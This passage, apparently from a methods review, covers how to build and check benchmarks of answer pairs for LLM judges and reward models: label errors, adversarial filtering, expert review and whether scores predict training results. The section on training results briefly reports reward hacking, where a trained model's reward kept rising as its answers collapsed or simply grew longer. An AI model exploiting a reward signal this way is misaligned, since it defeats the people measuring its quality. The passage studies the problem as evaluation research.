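where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason before answering made matters slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46.

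### Reducing the circularity

Answer keys and executed tests are the best remedy where they exist, because running code against test cases isn't affected by a language model's misconceptions. With them, a benchmark can include errors that no model would have detected. A model may still help by comparing answers with the key, as GPT-4o-mini did in JudgeBench. But a key removes only the bias that comes from having a model check the answers. JudgeBench's labels came from keys and tests, and Claude still lost 19.5 points when it judged its own pairs.

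Using several generators reduces that remaining bias. If five models each write a fifth of the pairs, an 8.4-point penalty on a judge's own pairs lowers its overall score by only about 1.7 points. The builder should report each judge's score on each generator's pairs, so that readers can compare two judges on pairs that neither wrote.

Yuan and colleagues went further by having their generators pool topics, rephrase one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the answer key. They also gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined result. This raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. But the method can't remove a mistake that most of the generators share, and the weighting may favor tests that contain it.

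Separate models for writing and checking stop one model from approving its own misconceptions, but the choice of checker involves a trade-off. Suppose a leading model labels 1,000 pairs and gets 80 wrong, and a second model flags every label it disagrees with. The average error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured imply roughly these results:

| Second checker | Wrong labels flagged, of 80 | Correct labels flagged, of 920 |
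|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 | 32 |
| A small open-weight model | 44 | 304 |

The small model finds more of the wrong labels because its mistakes have little in common with the leading model's (a correlation of about 0.07). But it is wrong about a third of the time, so it also flags many correct labels. If the builder deleted every flagged pair, the set would lose many of its hardest valid pairs. A person should read the flagged pairs instead, which in this example means reading 348 pairs to find 44 errors. The other 36 wrong labels would remain, so the person should also read a random sample of the unflagged pairs.

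In subjects without an answer key, a sample written by people is the only one of these remedies that can reveal errors no model would imagine. Experts should write the errors without first seeing a model's suggestions, preferably using mistakes they have seen in their own work. People share misconceptions too, but Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

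Even 200 human-written pairs would be a useful check, since a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If all judges score lower on the human-written pairs, those pairs may simply be harder. If one judge's score drops much more than the others', the model-written set probably overstates that judge's accuracy. The builder should then choose a judge based on the human-written pairs and collect more of them.

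## Telling hard pairs from ambiguous or mislabeled ones

When a judge's verdict contradicts the gold label, either the judge or the label is wrong, and the judge's score is the same either way. To find out which is wrong, a benchmark builder can give the pair to experts in the subject, let them take their time and use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and then show them the reason for the label.

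If the experts end up agreeing with the label, the pair is valid, and it is hard if judges often get it wrong. If the experts still disagree with one another, or think the answers are equally good, the pair is ambiguous. If they agree that the other answer is better, the pair is mislabeled.

Experts need time and an explanation of the suspected error because they can miss an error when reading quickly, just as a judge can. If they agree once someone points out the error, the pair was only hard. But they must be able to check the explanation themselves, since people also defer to confident claims, as MT-Bench's human raters sometimes did when GPT-4 disagreed with them.

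### The same two answers under three prompts

One of the damaged leap-year answers, "No, because 1900 is divisible by 100", leaves out the exception for multiples of 400. Whether the gold label is right to favor the original sentence depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | What experts would probably decide | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Was 1900 a leap year? Answer in one sentence and give the rule. | The original is better because the shorter answer does not give the full rule. | Valid, and hard if judges miss it |
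| Was 1900 a leap year? | Some want the full rule and others want the shorter answer. | Ambiguous |
| Was 1900 a leap year? Leave out anything that doesn't affect 1900. | The shorter answer is better because the exception does not affect 1900. | Mislabeled |

Under the first prompt, an expert might at first call the answers equal. Applying the shorter answer's reason to the year 2000 would settle the question, because the reason wrongly implies that 2000 was not a leap year. Under the second prompt, no calculation would help, because the experts disagree about what the user wants. A reviewer who only confirmed that the exception was missing would approve the label in all three cases.

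### Why filtering collects bad labels

A good filter judge should disagree with a wrong label almost every time, so adversarial filtering is much more likely to keep a mislabeled pair than a correctly labeled one.

Suppose a builder has 6,000 candidate pairs and 2% of them, or 120, are mislabeled. The filter judge contradicts the label on 90% of those, so 108 stay in. How much this matters depends on how many sound pairs the judge gets wrong:

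| Filter judge's error rate on sound pairs | Sound pairs kept | Mislabeled pairs kept | Mislabeled share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,176 | 108 | 8% |
| 2% | 118 | 108 | 48% |

In general, if a share m of the candidates is mislabeled, and the judge contradicts the label on a share d of those and a share e of the sound pairs, then

mislabeled share of the kept set = md / (md + (1 − m)e)

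A better filter judge makes e smaller, so bad labels make up a larger share of the kept set, even with no new bad labels. In the second row, even a perfect judge would score only 52%.

Using several filter judges doesn't solve this. Suppose three judges each get 20% of the sound pairs wrong, independently of one another, and contradict 90% of the wrong labels. If the builder keeps pairs where at least two judges disagree with the label, about 16% of the kept set is mislabeled, twice the share with one judge. If all three have to disagree, the share is 65%. Real judges share some mistakes, so more sound pairs would survive and the mislabeled shares would be lower, but requiring more judges to disagree would still raise them.

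Filtering also collects ambiguous pairs, though more slowly. If the label on such a pair is arbitrary, a judge will disagree with it about half the time, compared with 20% or 2% of the time for sound pairs.

### Label checks in JudgeBench-Pro

JudgeBench-Pro is close in size to this example, with a filter that kept 1,341 of 6,200 rewritten pairs, or 22%.

A model asked to make a wrong answer more tempting might accidentally make it right, so Lai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, check whether the two answers in a pair matched. It found matches in 40 of 610 original JudgeBench pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%). Human reviewers later removed 163 matching pairs, 12.2% of those the filter had kept.

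The share of pairs with matching answers rises at each step, as expected. If 8.5% of all 6,200 candidates had matching answers, there were about 530 such pairs, and the filter kept around 31% of them, compared with 21% of the others.

These figures are only roughly comparable, because a model made the first two counts and people made the third. The 1,838 rewritten pairs also exploit three biases, while the final set draws on ten. The difference between 6.6% and 8.5% is small enough to be due to chance. For code and open-ended questions, the reviewers consulted three language models, two of which, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were among the five judges that Lai and colleagues later tested.

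The 6.6% is surprising because JudgeBench paired answers that had received different grades. Some of the 40 may be programs that look equivalent although one fails a test. But Lai and colleagues report that the checking model was right about 99% of the time. If so, most of the matches are real, and a judge that guessed on these pairs and got every other pair right would average about 97%. The best recent score on JudgeBench is 94.7%, so there may be little room for improvement.

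At least two of four trained researchers reviewed each pair, and the other two settled disagreements. Agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). But for questions with a definite answer, the reviewers compared the two answers with each other, and Lai and colleagues don't describe checking them against a fresh solution. A pair whose answers differed could therefore have passed even if the answer key was wrong.

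Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks had copied errors from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions. One such error could appear in all ten rewritten versions of a pair in JudgeBench-Pro. If 12 of the 620 original pairs had a wrong key and the filter judge contradicted it on 90% of their versions, 108 of the final 1,178 pairs (9%) would be mislabeled.

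### Whether hardening changed the label

A correct label can also stop being correct when the builder makes the pair harder. This may have happened in Hard-Constructed, where Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each better answer and true statements to each worse one. Five of the seven judges scored at least 86% on the plain omissions but between 33% and 38% on the subset's 30 omission pairs. Those five included the four judges with the highest overall scores on the subset.

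Li and colleagues treat these scores as a measure of how sensitive judges are to missing conditions. The judges could notice omissions, since they had caught most of the plain ones. The extra statements might have made the worse answer look complete, so that the judges overlooked what was missing, which would be a real weakness worth exposing.

But the better answer might also have changed. Consider what the same treatment could do to the leap-year pair:

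- Better answer: "No, because under the rule adopted in 1583, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400."
- Worse answer: "No, because 1900 is divisible by 100, and the nearest leap years were 1896 and 1904."

The calendar reform took place in 1582, so the answer labeled better now contains the only false statement. The other answer still lacks the exception, but everything in it is true and it includes extra information, so an expert could reasonably choose either.

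This risk is greatest for omissions, because an answer that leaves something out may contain no false statement. The judges were asked which answer was "more accurate, complete, and reliable," but the prompt didn't rank those qualities, so they had no guidance on whether a small flaw matters more than a missing condition. When the planted error is an invented fact, the worse answer still contains a serious falsehood after hardening, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 81% of those pairs.

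Some of the labels are surely still correct. If an answer leaves out the condition that pregnant patients must not take a drug, no amount of true detail makes up for the omission. The label depends on how serious the omission is compared with the added flaw, so someone has to read each pair to decide.

Li and colleagues do not describe any such reading. They checked 431 plain pairs before the hardening, so that check would not have shown whether the labels were still correct afterwards.

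The scores don't settle this either. The two judges that did best on the hardened omissions, Llama-3.3-70B (57%) and GPT-4o-mini (52%), were among the weakest overall. This could be because stronger judges noticed the added flaw and weaker ones didn't. But weaker judges had also done relatively well on the plain omissions, perhaps because they favor longer answers. With 30 pairs, most of the scores are also compatible with guessing.

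The judges' explanations would be better evidence. If an explanation mentions the missing condition but the judge still prefers the other answer, the judge has weighed the two faults differently from the builder. If the explanation never mentions the condition, the judge probably missed it. The judges did write explanations, but Li and colleagues assessed them only when the verdict was correct. A builder could also test the two changes separately, adding only the flaw to some pairs and only the true statements to others. If most of the fall in accuracy came from the flaw, the labels would be in doubt.

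Until someone checks the labels, scores of 33% to 38% are weak evidence that strong judges can't detect omissions. The data file records the added flaw and statements for every pair, so reviewing these 30 pairs would not take long.

### Editing or discarding pairs with no better answer

When Zeng and colleagues cleaned LLMBar, they repaired some pairs and discarded others. One prompt asked for a question that requires a yes or no answer, and the two responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The source dataset labeled the lunch question as better, but both responses do what the prompt asks and no small edit would give one an advantage, so the team discarded the pair. They also discarded a pair of almost identical refusals to hack into someone's Facebook account. Expert readers later agreed on 94% of a sample of LLMBar.

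Another prompt asked for an inverted version of "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence, and the other swapped the nouns, giving "The snow was covered with trees." Each answer fits a possible reading of "invert." The team rewrote the prompt to ask for a syntactic inversion. Neither answer provided one, so the team replaced the second with "Covered with snow were the trees." The new pair has a clear winner because the prompt now has one meaning.

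Correcting a pair can change how hard it is. The cube question described earlier passed the adversarial filter while its supposedly better answer gave a surface area of 144 instead of 96, so ChatGPT's objections to that answer may have been justified. Once the team corrected the number, those verdicts were no longer evidence that the pair was difficult. A builder who edits a pair after filtering should therefore run the filter judges on it again.

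Judges will usually name a winner even when there may not be one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of strong answers and had two small OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times. The same models also scored each answer separately, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, though the gap within a pair could be larger.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. This share exceeded 20% for 8 of the 29 pairs and reached 56% for one. It can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie. The two judges' most common verdicts agreed on only 22 pairs.

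Repeating the comparison helps identify doubtful pairs, but stable verdicts don't prove that one answer is better. In Yagubyan's study, the judges' verdicts almost never changed on about half of the pairs, which could reflect a real difference in quality or a fixed preference for one style. Scores near the top of a scale also leave little room to show a difference. The study had no expert labels for these pairs, so it can't show which winning answers were actually better.

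### Using strong models to find bad labels

Few builders can afford to have experts read thousands of pairs, so they need a way to decide which ones to read first. Comparing the results of many models on each pair can help. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a hard pair with a correct label, but worse on a mislabeled pair, because they are better at finding the correct answer, which is marked wrong.

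Land and Bikel built a method on this idea. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, RM-Bench and both versions of RewardBench, and fitted a curve to each item:

chance of matching the label = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's general ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with its steepness set by a. The curve therefore runs from c, the chance that a very weak model matches the label, to d, the chance that a very strong one does. For a correctly labeled item, d should be close to 1, however hard the item is.

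They then fitted each item twice more, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the 874 of about 19,000 items for which the curve with d at 0 fitted better. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, not counting those without a single best answer, 95% were mislabeled.

A builder can get almost the same result with fewer than 114 models. When examples were ranked by how many of the ten strongest models contradicted the label, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabeled. Counting all the models instead gave only 73.5%, because weak models also contradict correct labels.

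These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models, so the method and the check both depend on what strong models believe. If all of those models shared a misconception, a valid and very hard item would count as mislabeled. Land and Bikel left out GPQA's expert-written science questions when they looked for wrong labels, because checking those labels requires the relevant expertise.

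Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found three common causes. The most frequent was a construction rule that marks an answer as better when it isn't. In RM-Bench, for example, readers may prefer a detailed answer with a small planted flaw to a very short correct one because the detailed answer is much more useful, so some of the reward models' failures on RM-Bench's hard comparisons may be defensible. In an item from the original RewardBench, the answer labeled better claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

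The other two causes were errors copied from source datasets and items with no single best answer. Copied errors are especially troublesome because benchmark builders who trust the source have no reason to look for them, and one wrong answer key can spread to many versions of the same question.

Known wrong labels can also help identify judges whose benchmark scores are suspect. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, matched 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, so its high scores on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench also deserve caution.

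In an audit of the HH-RLHF preference data, the number of labels judged wrong depended heavily on which models checked them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the dataset's 8,552 test pairs as unusual. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 of those labels as wrong. At least one of two other models agreed with it on 118 of the 191, and both agreed on 38. Much of HH-RLHF records people's tastes, so many of the disputed pairs may be ambiguous.

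A human label can be correct even when every judge rejects it, because the judges can all be wrong for the same reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes a pair on which every judge contradicted the human label, but their preferences were extremely sensitive to answer order. Benchmark builders should therefore swap the answers before counting a rejection as unanimous. If several strong judges from different developers contradict the label in both orders, an expert should read the pair.

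### A review procedure

The following procedure sorts pairs into the three kinds with a manageable amount of expert time:

1. Two experts judge each pair independently, with the answers in random order. They see neither the gold label nor the judges' verdicts, and they don't know which model wrote which answer.
2. Each expert chooses one answer or "no clear winner", and names the difference that decided it.
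3. If both choose the answer that the label calls better, for the reason the builder intended, the builder keeps the pair.
4. Otherwise, the experts read each other's reasons and the builder's, check them with any tools they need, and choose again.
5. The builder keeps the pair if both experts now support the label. If both support the other answer and the builder can confirm their reason, the builder corrects the label. All other pairs need rewriting or removal.

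The experts have to judge each pair without seeing its label, because someone who knows that the left-hand answer is supposed to be better will look for faults in the right-hand one and usually find some.

The experts' written reasons show whether they and the builder are judging the same thing. "The shorter answer would wrongly exclude 2000" is a good reason because anyone can check it. "The longer answer is more thorough" supports the same label, but it would also support a long answer full of errors. If both experts choose the intended answer because of a mistake the builder never noticed, the label is right but the pair tests something else. The builder should correct that mistake and show the pair to the experts again.

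Without a "no clear winner" option, experts have to guess when they see no difference. Suppose two experts pick at random on 100 pairs in which neither answer is better. They will agree on about 50 pairs, and about 25 of those shared choices will match the label. The builder would keep those 25 pairs as valid, although neither expert saw a difference.

The experts must also be able to solve the problem, because two careful readers who don't know the medicine behind a medical question may agree on a plausible but wrong answer. For a technical pair, it is safer to have one expert work out the answer before seeing either candidate, which also tests the answer key.

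### Reviewing pairs that judges get right

Pairs that judges miss contain more bad labels, so experts with limited time may review only those. But removing bad labels only from a judge's failures unfairly raises its score.

Suppose a set has 800 sound pairs and 200 ambiguous ones with arbitrary labels. Judges A and B are each right on 80% of the sound pairs and match half of the ambiguous labels, so both score 74%. The builder reviews everything that judge A missed and deletes the 100 ambiguous pairs found there. The other 100 ambiguous pairs, on which A happened to match the label, stay in the set and still count as successes. Judge B had matched about half of the deleted labels, so it loses successes as well as failures:

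| | Before the review, % | After deleting ambiguous pairs that A missed, % | After deleting all ambiguous pairs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 74 | 82 | 80 |
| Judge B | 74 | 77 | 80 |

The partial review scores A above its true accuracy of 80% and more than five points above B, although the two are equally good. A judge also gets credit for a mistake when it picks the worse answer and the label wrongly marks that answer as better, so a review of the judge's failures will never find that pair.

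Unflagged pairs can include many with bad labels. In the HH-RLHF audit, 31.5% of flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs had doubtful labels. If the second rate holds for the whole test set, about 1,570 of its pairs have doubtful labels, far more than the 450 that the audit flagged. Land and Bikel's method was much more selective, but 3% of the items it did not flag were still bad. That is roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 bad items among those it flagged.

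The builder should therefore mix a random sample of unflagged pairs with the flagged ones, without telling the experts which are which. In the example above, about 14 of every 100 pairs that judge A got right are ambiguous, so even a small sample would reveal the problem. If the sample contains many bad labels, the builder needs to review the rest of the set before deleting anything. If that takes too long, the builder should report each judge's score on both the full and cleaned sets, so readers can see how much the deletions changed the ranking.

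## Checking a finished set and replacing it as judges improve

A set with correct labels can still be of little use for choosing a judge. It may be too small to distinguish two judges, or it may rank them in an order that another builder couldn't reproduce. Before relying on the set, a builder should check that the differences between judges' scores are larger than chance would produce, that the ranking holds when the generator or the sample of pairs changes, and that the scores predict some result outside the set.

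### How large a difference has to be

For a judge with accuracy p on n unrelated pairs, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. For the same score on its 42 coding pairs, the margin is about 15 points, so the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. o3-mini got a perfect score on the coding pairs, but its true accuracy could be as low as about 92%. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,300 pairs.

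The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt are not, because a reward model that hasn't learned the relevant fact may get several of them wrong. Its 11,943 verdicts therefore provide much less information than verdicts on 11,943 separate prompts would.

When two judges see the same pairs, the margin on the gap between them depends on how often only one of them is right. Suppose the first judge scores 60% on 350 pairs and the second scores 66%:

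| | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Gap, points | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same mistakes | 14 pairs | 35 pairs | 6 | 3.9 |
| Mostly different mistakes | 63 pairs | 84 pairs | 6 | 6.8 |

The second judge is clearly better in the first row but not in the second. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the overall scores, so published results should include each judge's verdict on every pair.

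Resampling extends the same check to a whole ranking. The builder draws 350 pairs at random from the set of 350, allowing repeats, ranks the judges on the draw, and does this 1,000 times. If two judges swap places in a fifth of the draws, the builder should report them as tied. Li and colleagues used 1,000 such draws to put an interval around every score. Resampling only accounts for chance in the choice of pairs. To test the effect of changing the generator, the builder needs new pairs. In the generator changes described earlier, the rankings mostly held, but the scores moved a great deal.

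### Whether scores predict training results

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between reward models' scores on RM-Bench and the performance of language models trained on their rewards. For RewardBench they found 0.21 (p = 0.51). Both figures come from only four reward models, so the apparently large difference between them is uncertain. All four came from one series and differed in the preference data used to train them. The team used each to train a copy of the same model, then tested the copies on mathematics, code and safety.

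The p-values appear to be calculated from 12 points, one for each reward model in each subject. The three results from each reward model are not independent, and with only four points, one per reward model, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. Even with 12 points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The experiment is too small to show which benchmark predicts better.

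Malik and colleagues collected far more evidence for RewardBench 2. A small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The team chose a weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that picking among them hardly mattered. A developer choosing among a strong model's answers can't count on the same correlation.

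The picture changed when they used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests before training. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| Model the reward model was built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Nine tests after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
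| Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, with reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score produced almost no improvement in training, while one that scored 23 points lower did much better. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72, but it becomes −0.72 without the three very poor models included for contrast.

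Most of this reversal comes from the reward models' origins. Those built from Llama 8B Instruct, or trained on different prompts from the ones used to train the Tulu model, scored well on the benchmark but gave poor results when used for training. Among the nine good reward models that matched the Tulu model in both respects, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but training results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. RewardBench 2 could therefore rule out a terrible reward model for this purpose, but couldn't identify the best one. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. They advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than download the reward model itself.

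In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different popular reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original model. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Plain accuracy on pairs of answers that people had compared was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be as low as 0.2. The team also tried many measures, which makes it more likely that one would look good by luck.

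One reason accuracy predicts so unevenly is that a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, which training then exploits. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that scored 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2. A model trained with the first judge kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed even though its reward kept rising. When Gemini 3 Pro checked the judges' explanations against reference explanations, it found wrong reasons behind 20% of the first judge's correct verdicts and 37% of the second's. This is a single comparison between judges that differ in other ways, and Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, but the result fits what other teams have found. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that when a smaller reward model was used in training, rewards rose mainly because answers got longer, and that such exploitable habits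 mattered more than RewardBench scores.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings don't hurt training at all, and weights each mistake by its likely harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though its predictions were sometimes still weak.

A test set predicts results best when it resembles the judge's intended use. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), scores on a cultural knowledge benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in results among models trained with 17 reward models, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual benchmark. A builder who lacks the resources to train models can at least have each judge pick among several answers from the developer's own model and check the picks against an answer key.

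### Whether hard pairs matter in ordinary use

Someone who only wants to rank chatbots might object that hard pairs are the wrong thing to measure. If two answers are nearly equal, a wrong verdict does little harm, and such mistakes average out over hundreds of comparisons. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) develops this argument with the Bradley–Terry model. A text that is 0.2 points stronger than another should win 55% of the time, so the opposite verdict is unsurprising. A text that is 3 points stronger should win 95% of the time. In the calculation that turns verdicts into a ranking, reversing a verdict on the second pair counts 15 times as much as reversing one on the first.

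In one simulation, all the judges agreed with people on 60% of comparisons but made their mistakes on different pairs. Judges produced worse rankings when more of their mistakes fell on pairs of texts far apart in quality, even though their agreement scores stayed the same.

They then had six small judges compare school reading texts and student essays, 200 of each, and measured how often a judge kept its verdict when the order was swapped. Three of the judges did as follows on the reading texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding:

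| Judge | Verdict kept, all pairs, % | Closest quarter, % | Most distant quarter, % | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80 | 66 | 96 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78 | 72 | 90 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 9 | 46 | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, although the usual measure of consistency makes it look useless. Across both collections, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking quality, while consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25. Both figures rest on 12 points, so the true value of the second could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The judges were also small, and Brocai and Becker note that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as the models being ranked become nearly equal.

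If a judge will be used to rank chatbots of clearly different strength, then, it is better to test it by comparing its ranking with a ranking by people than by using a hard set. But "close" in this study means close in quality, and the two answers in a good hard pair are not close in quality. For example, "No, 1900 was not a leap year" is a much better answer than a polished essay concluding that it was, even if a judge has trouble telling which is right.

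A judge that misses such pairs may still rank chatbots correctly, depending on whether its mistakes favor one of them. Suppose chatbot X deserves to beat chatbot Y in 60% of comparisons, and the judge can't tell which answer is better in 40% of comparisons, regardless of which chatbot deserved to win. If it guesses in those cases, X still wins 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56% overall and ranks first, though confirming this takes nearly three times as many comparisons. If the judge instead picks the longer answer, and Y's is always longer, X wins only 36% and ranks below Y, an error that more comparisons won't correct.

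### When a hard set is the right test

Hard pairs matter most when a judge supplies rewards, because training can make even a rare weakness in the judge affect many of the trained model's answers. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted training results slightly better than its average accuracy did. Its ability to rank 20 chatbots in the right order, which Brocai and Becker recommend measuring, predicted almost nothing about those results. This finding is compatible with their recommendation, because a ranking averages over thousands of answers, whereas training acts on individual ones. Accuracy on ordinary human choices predicted people's votes on the trained models better than accuracy on right and wrong answers did, so a developer who wants a popular chatbot should test on both.

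The same applies to choosing among answers from one strong model, where few of the differences are easy to judge. Suppose one of 16 candidates is right, and a judge with 95% accuracy on pairs compares it with each of the others. If the judge's errors are independent, the right answer wins all 15 comparisons only 46% of the time.

A hard set is also the right test for a judge that will supervise a model stronger than itself, because the stronger model's remaining mistakes are likely to be ones the judge can't catch. Pairs from weaker models mostly contain mistakes the judge can already catch.

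### Saturation and leakage

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score near the highest level yet reached and can't be reliably told apart. If the models can't be told apart but score well below what is possible, progress has only stalled and may resume. The researchers found that 29 of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often.

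That count depends on their decision to treat a set of n items as if it had only √n, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. JudgeBench's 350 pairs would count as about 19, which makes gaps between judges look less reliable than they are. When they used the full number of items, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (of five), although the order from most to least saturated barely changed. For a single set, the ordinary margin of error is a better guide to when it has stopped separating judges.

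A high score can also mean that the pairs leaked into training data. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models scored up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, while top reward models reached only 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect leakage because RewardBench took its mathematics pairs from PRM800K, a collection of marked solutions widely used to train reward models. But JudgeBench was built to be harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove leakage. A better test is to build new pairs by the same method and see which judges do worse on them than on the original pairs.

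Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which they hadn't tuned to either version. They read this as a possible sign that developers had optimised for the first version.

They also report that leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new version, but some of that drop comes from its four-answer format. A judge that is right on 93% of pairs would pick the right answer out of four only about 80% of the time if its three comparisons were independent. Conversely, when Lai, Huang and colleagues split RewardBench 2 into pairs, most of the judges they tested scored around 90%, and the top five were within 1.4 points of one another. Going back to four answers would spread the scores out again without new questions.

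### Fresh questions, held-back pairs and rebuilt sets

Fresh source questions are the most direct protection against leakage. JudgeBench draws on LiveBench, which releases new questions every month, and Frick and colleagues can collect new Chatbot Arena votes at any time. RewardBench 2 takes about 70% of its prompts from real, previously unpublished user requests, and its team checked them for overlap with 20 common tests. But fresh questions are not necessarily harder, so they do little to prevent saturation. The supply of questions that strong models get wrong is also shrinking.

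Holding pairs back keeps them out of public training data, but outsiders then can't check the labels, which is a serious loss because many benchmarks contain bad labels. The pairs also stop being fully private once the builder sends them to a company's model for judging. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks lasted longer, though only 4 of their 60 were private. A sensible compromise is to publish half the pairs and compare each judge's scores on the two halves. With 350 pairs in each half and scores near 80%, a score more than about 6 points higher on the public half would be suspicious.

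Rebuilding the set with a newer generator can restore its difficulty as well as replace leaked answers. Anyone can use another model to repeat the procedures described by Liu and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. The programs are easy to rerun, but the human checks take more work. Of Liu and colleagues' 519 initial chat prompts, fewer than 200 remained after the checks on their answers. Rebuilding also doesn't help if the questions themselves have leaked, because a judge that has memorized the answer to a question can apply it to any new pair.

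The builder should usually rebuild the set from fresh questions and keep a small part of each new version private for a few months. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so the builder should run several older judges on both. If they all score about 8 points lower on the new version, it is about 8 points harder, and the builder should add that much to a new judge's score before comparing it with scores on the old version. The old version can still be used for weaker judges whose scores on it differ.

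### What to publish with a set

Most of the problems in earlier sections are easier to find when the builder records how the pairs came about. A release should document at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Generators | The model and version that wrote each answer, and the prompts used |
| Filter judges | Their names and versions, and the rule for keeping a pair |
| Label source | Construction, answer key, tests or experts for each pair, with the rate of agreement |
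| Discarded pairs | The pairs themselves, with the reason for dropping each one |
| Scoring rule | The judge's full prompt, the treatment of ties and order, and the score from guessing |
| Results by error type | Scores with margins of error, and every judge's verdict on every pair |

Discarded pairs are what benchmark builders are most likely to leave out of a release. Malik and colleagues report that they dropped about 30% of their factual items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed. An expert with those items could find out how many were ambiguous and how many were valid pairs that one of the two models couldn't judge.

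Results by error type matter because the benchmark's builder chooses the mix of errors. When Malik and colleagues tried different sources of wrong answers for their factual section, reward models had the most trouble with mistakes that models had made unprompted, and less with mistakes made on request. There weren't enough unprompted mistakes to fill the section, so the team combined 213 items of that kind with 269 that included requested errors. A different ratio would have raised or lowered every score, and readers can tell by how much only if results are reported separately for each type.
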